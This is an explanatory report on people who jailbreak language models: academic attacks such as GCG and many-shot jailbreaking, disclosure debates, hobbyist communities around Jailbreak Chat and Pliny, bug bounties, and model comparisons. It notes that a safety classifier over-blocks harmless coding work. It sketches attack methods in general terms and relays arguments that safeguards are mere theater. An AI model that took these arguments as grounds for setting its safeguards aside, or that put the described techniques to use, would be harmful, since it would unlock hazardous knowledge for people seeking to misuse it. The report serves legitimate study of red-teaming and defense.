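# The LLM jailbreaking community: academic attack researchers and hobbyist jailbreakers

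## What a jailbreak is and how researchers came to publish them

A jailbreak is a way to get past an AI model's safeguards by prompting it. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. People were jailbreaking large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some do it for research, some as a hobby, some for pay, and some because they want the harmful answer.

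A language model trained on vast amounts of text picks up some knowledge that can be used to hurt people. Developers therefore train it further to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Javier Rando, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, described refusal in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) as a security feature, because the model still has the hazardous knowledge and a jailbreak unlocks it. The word comes from the iPhone, whose owners "jailbreak" the operating system to get extra features.

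This kind of refusal is trained into the model itself. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful, so it may still block them after someone has talked the model out of refusing. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has both, and Anthropic also uses access controls and after-the-fact monitoring. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's to block many requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. This interrupts some people's ordinary coding work.

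Jailbreaks differ in how much they unblock, so a headline saying that someone has "jailbroken" a model could mean several things. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats universal jailbreaks as the most worrying kind and rates narrow ones as usually low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do so little with them. It also describes an even milder category, in which the user only gets the model to do something the classifier was blocking out of caution. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though it thought that making any model completely immune was probably impossible.

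The people who find jailbreaks fall roughly into four groups. Academic researchers, at universities and in company laboratories, publish papers. Hobbyists work in their own time and post their results online. Paid red-teamers attack systems to find weaknesses, usually with the owner's permission. Companies hire some of them and reward others through bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. Criminals want to use what the model produces and have good reason to keep working techniques secret, so outsiders know much less about this group.

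The groups overlap, since a hobbyist who collects a bounty is temporarily a paid red-teamer. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard, helped OpenAI test the technology behind ChatGPT before its release. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has spent years breaking machine learning systems, helped jailbreak Anthropic's chatbot two years before leaving Google DeepMind to join the company. He explained the move in *Career Update* (2025).

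### GCG and many-shot jailbreaking

That earlier work, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, is still the best-known paper in the field. Until 2023, most jailbreaks took a lot of manual effort, and companies could often patch them easily. On 27 July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and Google DeepMind published the method that researchers now call GCG. They showed that software could produce jailbreaks automatically and in almost unlimited numbers. They also showed that jailbreaks developed on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards anyone can therefore remove, worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had been attacking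 Meta's open model when one member decided to try ChatGPT, and they were surprised that the attack worked.

Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attack earlier in the week they published it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* also names Meta. The researchers then released their method and code, writing that they thought it proper to "disclose this research in full". Metz noted, however, that they published only some of the working attack strings and held back others to limit misuse.

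Zou and colleagues published their technique because it was easy to implement, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and, in their view, any determined team would have found it. Handmade jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so they judged the added harm to be small "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as companies let models act on their own, and wanted people to see the problem before then.

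A longer wait before publication would probably have changed little. Advance notice normally gives companies time to fix a flaw, but in this case they could only block the particular strings in the paper. Nobody knew how to stop the attack in general, and researchers had already spent about ten years failing to stop similar attacks on image-recognition systems.

The following spring, Anthropic published an attack that worked on its own model, Claude, as well as on other companies' models. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024) showed that the much longer inputs newer models accept had created a new way to get past safety training. Before releasing the public description and full paper, the company had briefed other AI developers, shared the details in confidence with academics and competitors, and added some protections to its own systems. It reported that one countermeasure cut the attack's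 success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. A version by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, appeared that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing. The flaw had proved hard to fix, and more people working on it might speed up a solution. The company wanted AI developers to make a habit of telling each other about such flaws. The attack was so simple that somebody else would probably find it soon. And models at the time did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks", so it was a good time to practise on them.

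Both teams argued that others would find the attack anyway and that the models could not yet do much damage. The first argument may hold for any simple technique. The second would hold only until models became more capable, as both teams more or less acknowledged. By June 2026 Anthropic was describing Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Even if the decisions to publish in 2023 and 2024 were right, they are weak precedents for publishing a working jailbreak of a model like that.

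### Academic norms

Academics expect results to be reproducible, credit to go to whoever finds something first, and independent reviewers to check a paper before a conference accepts it. Security researchers also expect coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer about a flaw first and publishing only after there has been time to fix it. These norms conflict when the result is a jailbreak, because the easiest way to let others reproduce an attack is to publish it.

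Researchers disagree about whether to publish the jailbreaks themselves. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a public benchmark that archives them so that researchers can compare every new attack or defence on the same footing, in the hope of speeding up research, "especially on the defense side". *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends keeping exact prompts, reusable templates and attack code out of public view, both to limit misuse and because developers who can see the test may tune their models to pass it without making them safer in general. Authorised auditors can still inspect the full evidence, and timestamped submissions show who found each jailbreak first.

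Practice is mixed, at least in the neighbouring field of AI agents that hack computers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers from that field and found that half released their code or prompts and half withheld them. Release was more common among preprints (68%) than among peer-reviewed papers (40%). In the papers that withheld material, the survey found no other concrete protective step. Keeping a prompt secret protects the public to some degree, but it does not alert the developer that anything needs fixing.

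Notice periods vary just as much. In a 2024 podcast, Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, Carlini described how he and his co-authors found a way to copy part of a commercial model. They got OpenAI's written permission before running the attack on its models, and gave every affected company 90 days to fix the problem, the usual period in computer security. The GCG paper gave a few days' notice. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over longer conversations, notified none of the three companies whose models it tested, on the grounds that the successful approaches were already widely known. That is a defensible reading of the norm, since a developer gains little from hearing about an old flaw again, but it leaves authors to decide what counts as new.

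Peer review catches fewer flaws than an outsider might assume. Carlini (2024) described a top conference accepting a defence with impossible claims, as it had the year before. He broke the defence by changing one line of code. The authors sent fixes, which he also tested, and for the third time a one-line change was enough.

### Why researchers attack

Carlini has also written an essay on why he attacks systems. Asked about it on the Latent Space podcast, he first said that he thinks it's fun. He added that nobody can know which systems are secure without knowing the best attacks. He would rather the best attack be public, so people can prepare for it, than have somebody find it, keep it secret for a few months and then try it on everything. People often tell him to build defences instead, but he said he has tried and finds it dull. His doctoral thesis had to include a chapter on a defence,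 and that chapter never became a paper.

Carlini also wrote that research on the security flaws of machine learning should be "open by default", because no single organisation will work everything out alone. He left DeepMind largely because getting papers approved there had become difficult. Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the GCG paper, gave a more conventional motive, telling Carnegie Mellon University that learning to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong defence, and that many defences for image classifiers build directly on the attacks.

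Career advancement is also a motive for publishing jailbreaks, though researchers mention it less often when asked about themselves. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack paper has a ready-made story, in which everyone trusts a system and the authors break it. A defence paper has to claim that a method withstands every attack the authors tried, and a new attack can overturn that claim after publication. If attacks are easier to publish, researchers who need publications will write more attack papers, whatever the field needs.

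### Are more jailbreak papers worth writing?

Rando thinks the field now has far too many jailbreak papers. The early ones, GCG among them, showed that refusal training breaks under manipulated inputs and that attackers can automate the manipulation. Since then, Rando argued, jailbreaking has turned into a new ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. A typical paper takes a known weakness in a known model, varies the attack slightly and reports a success rate 5% higher. As evidence that such gains matter little, Rando noted that researchers testing a model's robustness still use the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors.

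The post contrasts this with buffer overflows, a classic software flaw in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. After the original article on exploiting them, security researchers did not write hundreds of papers on further overflows. The important contributions were fundamentally new kinds of exploit, or defences. Rando advises researchers not to work on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason, such as breaking a defence whose makers claim it is robust.

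Another problem is that the 5% may not be real. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, and another AI model often does the grading. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that one such number is incomplete, because variants of the same attack can score differently under otherwise identical conditions. It also cites earlier work showing that the score depends on the system's settings and the attacker's budget, and that unreliable graders can inflate it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that the model grading the final answers is sometimes the same one that guided the attack. It advises readers not to treat a difference between two attacks as established unless the researchers repeated their runs and clearly stated which requests they tested. Carlini and Rando agree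 on this issue. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argued that poor evaluation had already slowed research on much simpler problems and that language models have made matters worse.

Some colleagues replied to Rando that even incremental papers draw people into the field and build knowledge that may be useful later. Rando largely agreed, but thought the same people would achieve more by working on other problems.

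*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (July 2026) offers a better reply. It proposes valuing an attack by how much safer a model becomes when its developer uses that attack for red-teaming. In the paper's experiments, an attack's success rate was only weakly related to its usefulness for defence. The attacks with the most individual value did not necessarily make the best set, presumably because some of them teach a model the same thing. So an attack with a low success rate could still be useful for defence, and readers could not identify such attacks from the success rates that most papers report.

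On this view, Rando is right to complain about chasing success rates, but a variant of a known attack can still be worthwhile. That is a good reason to collect varied attacks but a weaker reason to write a paper about each, since developers can generate more variants for training automatically, as GCG showed in 2023. Reviewers can also reward other kinds of work. The 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted *SoK* (2026), a survey that tests existing attacks and defences side by side. The programme committee said it chose the paper for organising the field and offering a better method of evaluation.

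## What interviews and online communities show about hobbyists

Hobbyists wrote many of the handmade jailbreaks that were already circulating when Zou and colleagues published GCG. Some of those appeared on Jailbreak Chat, a website that Alex Albert set up in early 2023 while studying computer science at the University of Washington. Albert collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own. Visitors could submit prompts, try other people's and vote on how well each one worked.

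Albert compared getting a forbidden answer to reaching the next level of a video game, as Rachel Metz reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (2023). He had got ChatGPT to give directions for building weapons. He also used jailbreaks to make it imitate Ernest Hemingway. ChatGPT would do this without a jailbreak, but he thought the jailbroken version came closer to Hemingway's concise style. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research group, saw mostly "playful hacker behavior", in a tradition going back to the telephone hackers of the 1950s, but added that others could use the same tricks less playfully.

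### What jailbreakers said in interviews

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were deliberately making language models misbehave. PLOS One published the study in 2025, but the interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee who else to talk to. They stopped when new interviews were adding little.

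The group included professors, PhD students, employees of Microsoft and Google, an artist, and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Some attacked models for a living, but most did it in their own time. When the researchers asked what they called the activity, only two used the word "jailbreaking". The most common answer, from six people, was "prompt engineering", and a few preferred terms like "alchemy" and "spellcasting".

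The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They tagged more than 2,000 passages from nearly 27 hours of recordings, using 265 tags. They then sorted the tags into 16 categories, such as motivation and community, and worked out how the categories were related. One of the interviewees joined them as a third annotator, so the analysis partly reflects an insider's view. They mostly avoided exact counts, using "most" for more than 14 people and "many" for 7 to 13.

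Most of the interviewees attacked models because they enjoyed it. One described idly wondering whether a model would do something, then spending an hour or two on trial and error. Another said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

Many also worried about harm, though often not the kind in the news. Several doubted that offensive language was the most serious problem. Interviewees most often mentioned misinformation, automated hacking, and products that anyone who can type can tamper with because they take instructions in ordinary language. One interviewee had seen a website that generated illustrated stories for children. After the interviewee explained the weakness, other people got the site to produce pictures of people being beheaded. Another wanted the public to see how quickly a clever opponent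 could break a model, so that nobody would believe OpenAI had the technology under control.

Some people had more practical reasons for jailbreaking. One wanted a company to hire them to do it, and many mentioned the recognition they got for a good post.

Hobbyists also relied heavily on each other. One interviewee estimated that there were perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who shared ideas in group chats and built on them as in improvised comedy. They were careful about credit, and one person who published a round-up of jailbreaks insisted that most of the examples were other people's. Most had no system for keeping track of their prompts or results, although many thought they should, and a lot of what the community knew existed only in scattered screenshots. Even so, professionals learned from them. One paid red-teamer said their team had started with an academic framework, then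 started over and copied what people were doing on Twitter.

All of this evidence comes from people who were willing to talk. Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but they acknowledge that people were unlikely to tell them about a crime, and they were studying people who shared jailbreaks openly. Someone who wanted the harmful answer had little reason to post about it and would probably not have been in the sample. The researchers also had trouble recruiting people other than men, and only four of the twelve they approached agreed.

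The timing of the interviews is a bigger problem. Nobody could have been jailbreaking ChatGPT for more than about two months, so the interviews cannot show who kept going once the novelty wore off, or why people who arrived later took it up. They also cannot show how the same people would feel about attacking a model that could do much more damage. Inie and colleagues call the findings a snapshot.

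### What a year of posts adds

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what people posted rather than interviewing them. They collected prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites (including Jailbreak Chat) and two existing datasets. Relying mainly on posters' own labels, they counted 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts.

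At least 803 accounts had posted a jailbreak, and 632 of them posted only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared about nine each. (There is no known link between these accounts and the 28 interviewees.) The most prolific account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

The main source of jailbreaks also shifted in 2023, from Reddit and Discord to one website, FlowGPT. Until August, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks in any month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, but two of the three websites had supplied nothing since June. Some of the Discord servers had also gone quiet by then. Shen and colleagues interpret the shift as a change in users' habits, and note that people had begun to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a ready-made service.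 The data are decent evidence that FlowGPT became popular, but weaker evidence that hobbyists in general were leaving forums.

The paper also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of prompts with similar wording rather than groups of people.

The posts fit the interviews on some points. Interviewees said they borrowed and adapted each other's ideas, and successful jailbreaks did produce many variants. The 11 largest clusters spanned an average of seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days, while smaller clusters typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The posts also show the small, persistent core that interviewees described. But by a rough count, the 28 accounts in that core shared only about 250 jailbreaks, while people who posted once shared more than twice as many in total. Interviewing the most active people therefore misses a large, casual group who may have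 had different reasons for taking part.

The posts also show more secrecy than the interviews suggest. One cluster of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the comments and found posters asking others not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

Counting posts is a poor way to find out why people wrote them. Shen and colleagues call the accounts that shared jailbreaks "adversarial" or "malicious", whereas Inie and colleagues include non-malicious intent in their definition of what they studied. Neither team had much evidence about the intentions of the hundreds of people who posted a jailbreak once. But the prompts contain some clues. In one test, a jailbroken ChatGPT refused to write campaign emails because its "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires". Whoever wrote that jailbreak presumably wanted sexual content, a motive that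 Inie and colleagues don't describe. The jailbreak came from a cluster found only on FlowGPT, so people there may have had different motives than the enthusiasts on Twitter.

### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, is pseudonymous and probably the best-known hobbyist. In an interview with VentureBeat (2024), Pliny reported starting about nine months earlier, which would be around August 2023, with no previous experience of jailbreaking anything. But VentureBeat dates the founding of Pliny's Discord server, BASI, to May 2023, so one of the dates is probably wrong.

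Pliny is known for jailbreaking new models soon after their release and announcing it on X. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on the morning of 13 May 2024, and about four hours later Pliny posted a prompt that got past its safeguards. Until OpenAI blocked the prompt, anyone could copy it and have GPT-4o write explicit lyrics or attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray. Pliny was still doing this in late 2025. In *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a Latent Space podcast episode with Pliny, a host recalled that GPT-5.1 had been jailbroken after about a day. These announcements show that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, but explicit lyrics are weak evidence that the same prompt would unlock anything dangerous.

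Some of Pliny's motives resemble those in the interview study. Pliny expressed to VentureBeat an intense dislike of being told that something is impossible, and described each new jailbreak as a personal victory over companies with far more people and money. Pliny's other motives are more political. On the podcast, Pliny called jailbreaking a matter of freedom of information and freedom of speech, and argued that people's minds will become so closely tied to AI that limits on one will limit the other. Pliny had also told VentureBeat that removing restrictions on AI would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

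Pliny thinks most safeguards are a waste of effort. When a host of the podcast compared them to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective without achieving much, Pliny broadly agreed, saying that they help with public relations and business customers but have very little to do with real safety. Pliny argues that there will always be another way in because models keep gaining new features, and that an experienced attacker who runs into a safeguard will switch to a different model. Pliny also believes that safeguards make models less capable and less creative.

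The argument about switching to a less protected model works when that model is about as capable, but not when the newest model can do something dangerous that the others can't. Pliny's own experience also suggests that Pliny's 2024 phrase "relatively fruitless" is too strong. In the same interview, Pliny said that services with filters that wipe the whole conversation were among the hardest to jailbreak. On the podcast, Pliny conceded that companies were sometimes finding cleverer ways to lock down particular areas. A safeguard that slows down a specialist may stop many less skilled or less persistent people.

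Pliny's claim that companies rarely fix a jailbreak completely has better support. Pliny says a prompt that seems to have stopped working usually needs only a few retries or a small change. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, Shen and colleagues found that most of the jailbreaks they tested worked less than 10% of the time, but that light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective ones from 48% to 86%. The result is three years old and may not apply to models with newer safeguards.

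### BASI and BT6

BASI began with Pliny and a handful of friends from Twitter, who set each other challenges. By December 2025 it had about 40,000 members, according to Latent Space. John V, who works with Pliny, described it as a grassroots mix of people interested in prompting, jailbreaking and red-teaming, but didn't say how many of them only read. BASI wasn't among the six Discord servers that Shen and colleagues monitored, so their count of jailbreak posts, the most detailed from 2023, leaves out what became one of the hobby's main meeting places.

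Members of the BASI server have told Pliny that they learned jailbreaking there, and the server runs competitions and small giveaways. John V said that several AI security startups collect what members post and use it to build products. If so, hobbyists are contributing to defences, whether or not they think those defences work.

BT6 is a smaller group, also led by Pliny and John V. It has 28 members, whom it vets for skill and integrity, according to Latent Space's notes for the episode. It tests whole systems, including any email accounts, browsers and other tools a model can use. Pliny said the group tries to avoid contracts to make a model's personality more restrained. It would rather look for ways an AI agent might leak someone's credit card details, and it recommends fixing the surrounding system before retraining the model.

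### Hobbyist norms and paid work

Hobbyists care about credit, as academics do, but they get it by being recognized as the first to post a jailbreak rather than by publishing papers. Pliny's prompts often include a signature. Pliny says it has since appeared in unrelated WhatsApp messages because companies trained their models on the published prompts.

This can lead to resentment when academics publish something that hobbyists think they already knew. According to Latent Space's notes, attacks spread over several messages were obvious to hackers years before researchers "discovered" them. The interviews partly support this. Inie and colleagues recorded a participant describing such an attack in the winter of 2022–23, and note that later research gave it a name. But hobbyists who know that an attack works seldom measure how often it works and on which models. On Jailbreak Chat, visitors voted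 for prompts after trying them. The votes quickly showed whether an attack worked for other people, but they didn't provide a success rate that could be compared with others.

Hobbyists differ most sharply from security researchers over disclosure. A security researcher would normally tell OpenAI first and wait, whereas Pliny posted the GPT-4o jailbreak for everyone at once. Pliny called this "a public service" that helps companies do their job. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution had used the same phrase in the title of its 2023 interview with Albert, *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*. Developers can fix the jailbreaks they see, and Inie and colleagues thought open sharing was part of the reason that many of their participants' techniques had stopped working. But everyone else sees the jailbreak at the same time, which does little harm if it produces explicit lyrics and much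 more if it produces help with a serious crime.

Companies were interested in hobbyists early on. Rachel Metz reported that in spring 2023 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme. OpenAI said it encouraged people to test the limits of its models but might warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its rules. By 2024 Pliny had received several warnings but no bans, and was already doing contract red-teaming.

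Albert, who was known for breaking models, moved into a job that had little to do with it. By the time Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, he was leading its developer relations, helping outside programmers use its models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*.

Paid work is harder to reconcile with the hobbyists' belief in openness. BASI requires its partners to publish the data from any joint project, and Pliny fell out with Anthropic over the same issue during the company's 2025 jailbreaking challenge. According to Latent Space's notes, BT6 isn't interested in work if it can't publish the data. John V was more flexible in the conversation itself, saying "We're open source up until we can't be". Some companies offer early access to a new system only to testers who agree to keep quiet about it, and BT6 accepts those terms if the alternative is not testing the system.

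## What bounties, public challenges and controlled tests found

Bounties, challenges and tests that run the same attacks on several models provide some of the information missing from a jailbreak posted on X, such as how many other people tried and failed, how long it took, and whether the answers were useful.

### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by new safety classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company listed the kinds of content to allow and to block, had Claude generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

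An earlier prototype had already gone through a private bounty, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to jailbreak it for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. According to VentureBeat, the most successful approaches exploited the scoring rules more than they defeated the safeguards, and Anthropic's researchers concluded that "attackers tend to target a system's weakest component".

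The public challenge used a version that was cheaper to run and refused fewer harmless requests. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, the classifiers had cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In the challenge, which ran from 3 to 10 February, human attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. There was no prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

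Nobody passed in the first five days. The Decoder (2025) reported the first complete pass on 9 February, when there was still no universal jailbreak. By the end, four entries had cleared every level. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline universal, because it required feeding in parts of the last answer and making substantial changes for some other questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that the other two winners used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic added prizes and paid the four entries $55,000 in total.

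Anthropic estimated that participants had spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, so the payout averaged about $15 an hour. The four winning entries received an average of $13,750 each, and everyone else received nothing. Anthropic counted 339 participants, but its chart shows the same number passing the first question, so people who failed that question may be missing from the count. If their hours are missing too, the real hourly figure was lower.

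One universal jailbreak was enough to prove that the classifiers could be beaten. If the challenge had lasted five days instead of seven, the same classifiers would have looked unbroken, so a challenge that produces no jailbreak can't prove that classifiers are unbeatable.

The hours are at best a rough guide to difficulty, since they mix experts with people who tried it for an evening. Anthropic said its entrants had two advantages over real attackers. They got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defences. But a real attacker has more than a week and may need only one of the eight answers.

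The grader, a version of Claude that compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, also made mistakes. It sometimes refused to read the material, as it did with about 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of the two people who had got stuck on the last question, so these errors probably didn't keep anyone from winning a prize.

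### Pliny's objections

On the day the challenge opened, VentureBeat reported that an interface bug had let several people, including Pliny, advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model, so the levels they reached are not evidence of a jailbreak.

Pliny's other objection was about the data participants had produced. According to Latent Space, Pliny wanted Anthropic to make it open source. The objection was partly fair, because Anthropic had said that one purpose of the challenge was to gather data for improving its defences, and most of the people supplying that data were unpaid. But the full record would have included a working universal jailbreak for questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic could have released the failed attempts, or shared the rest with vetted researchers, without making that jailbreak public.

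Anthropic published totals, the winners' names and general descriptions of what had worked. It didn't mention the bug or the request for the data in its account of the results.

### How the bounties changed

For years most developers paid nothing for jailbreaks. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its first bug bounty, in 2023. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks. Google excluded jailbreaks from its programme, and Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws.

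Companies can rarely fix a jailbreak completely, so those that pay for jailbreaks have tended to set a narrow test, offering a prize for a technique that gets a model to answer every question on a fixed list about one dangerous subject.

| Programme | Top reward | Who could enter | What won it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from August 2024 | $15,000 | Invited researchers | One jailbreak for ten questions |
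| Anthropic, February 2025 | $20,000 | Anyone | One jailbreak for eight questions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Invited researchers | A verified universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | $25,000 | Vetted applicants | One prompt for ten questions |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | $50,000 | Vetted applicants | A universal jailbreak for a set biology challenge |

The May 2025 bounty ended on the 18th. Anthropic then moved the participants to a new bounty for Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public sites (Anthropic, 2025).

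In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for cases where AI agents cause harm or where someone takes control of another user's agent. Jailbreaks are out of scope and go to private programmes instead. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its temporary biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

Applicants to the private programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), that agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. The winning prompt had to work from a fresh chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation. It is sensible to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but the agreement also covered failed attempts, so outsiders couldn't learn how many people had tried or for how long. OpenAI didn't say in July whether anyone had won the $25,000,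 which makes the increase hard to interpret. It may have meant that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, or that too few skilled people were applying.

Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for security researchers who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It seeks reports of techniques that get past the model's blocks on tasks such as writing malware or building working exploits. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, doesn't count, and Anthropic publishes those prompts itself. The announcement doesn't give a reward amount.

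### Complaints about low pay and secrecy

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the companies' programmes are too narrow and opaque. It reports that OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities since July 2025, and that payouts over the latest three months averaged the $250 minimum.

Those figures are less damning than they look. OpenAI announced the public programme on 25 March 2026 and the post was online by early June, so the six awards came in a little over two months rather than almost a year. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, so its average payout doesn't show what jailbreakers earn. The post also objects to a rule that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time, but OpenAI's announcement applies that rule only to attacks that hijack someone else's agent.

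The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because OpenAI doesn't explain publicly which reports it accepts or why. Researchers therefore can't tell whether six awards mean that the products have few flaws or that the company is reluctant to pay, though the post considers robust products the most likely explanation. The post suggests that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the dangerous details removed, which would help people decide whether a bounty is worth their time. It also recommends a clearer way for people without a track record to take part, which would matter most to hobbyists.

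### When a jailbreak is empty

A model can stop refusing and still give the attacker nothing useful. Its answer may be wrong, too vague to use, or available from any search engine. Anthropic illustrates the last case with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw would have been alarming then, but is useless now that every scanner detects it.

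Many academic studies used to count an attack as successful if the model's reply began by agreeing to help. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI testing nonprofit FAR.AI, thinks this method is now badly broken. He explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that OpenAI trains models to answer the harmless part of a dangerous request. Someone who asks how to build explosives might get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture, which a grader that looks only for agreement would count as a jailbreak.

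Jailbreaking might also make a model less competent, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. Kristina Nikolić, Florian Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured it on a model trained to refuse math questions, whose answers are easy to check. Accuracy fell by as much as 92% when they jailbroke the model. More recently, Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that the tax had almost disappeared in newer frontier models. The results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different models, but the newer one matters more for current risks. Gleave thinks nobody should count on jailbroken models giving bad answers.

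FAR.AI designed its own grader with these problems in mind. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI model separately scores how fully each answer complies, whether it addresses what the attacker wanted, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. The researchers compiled that expected content beforehand from the answers of a jailbroken open-weight model. An answer counts only if it passes on all three scores.

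They then compared the grader with human judgments of 600 answers, and the two agreed 89% of the time. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of the real ones, so it is much more likely to undercount jailbreaks than to overcount them. The human labellers were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work. A pass means an answer was specific and relevant enough for an expert to evaluate.

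### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues used this grader to compare the leading models from four companies. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, or cyber.

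| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area, and nearly half were for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

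This standard is easier to meet than the one the companies' bounties use. A technique that works 75% of the time would get through ten questions in a row, with one try at each, about 6% of the time, so many of the jailbreaks FAR.AI counted would probably not have won OpenAI's prize.

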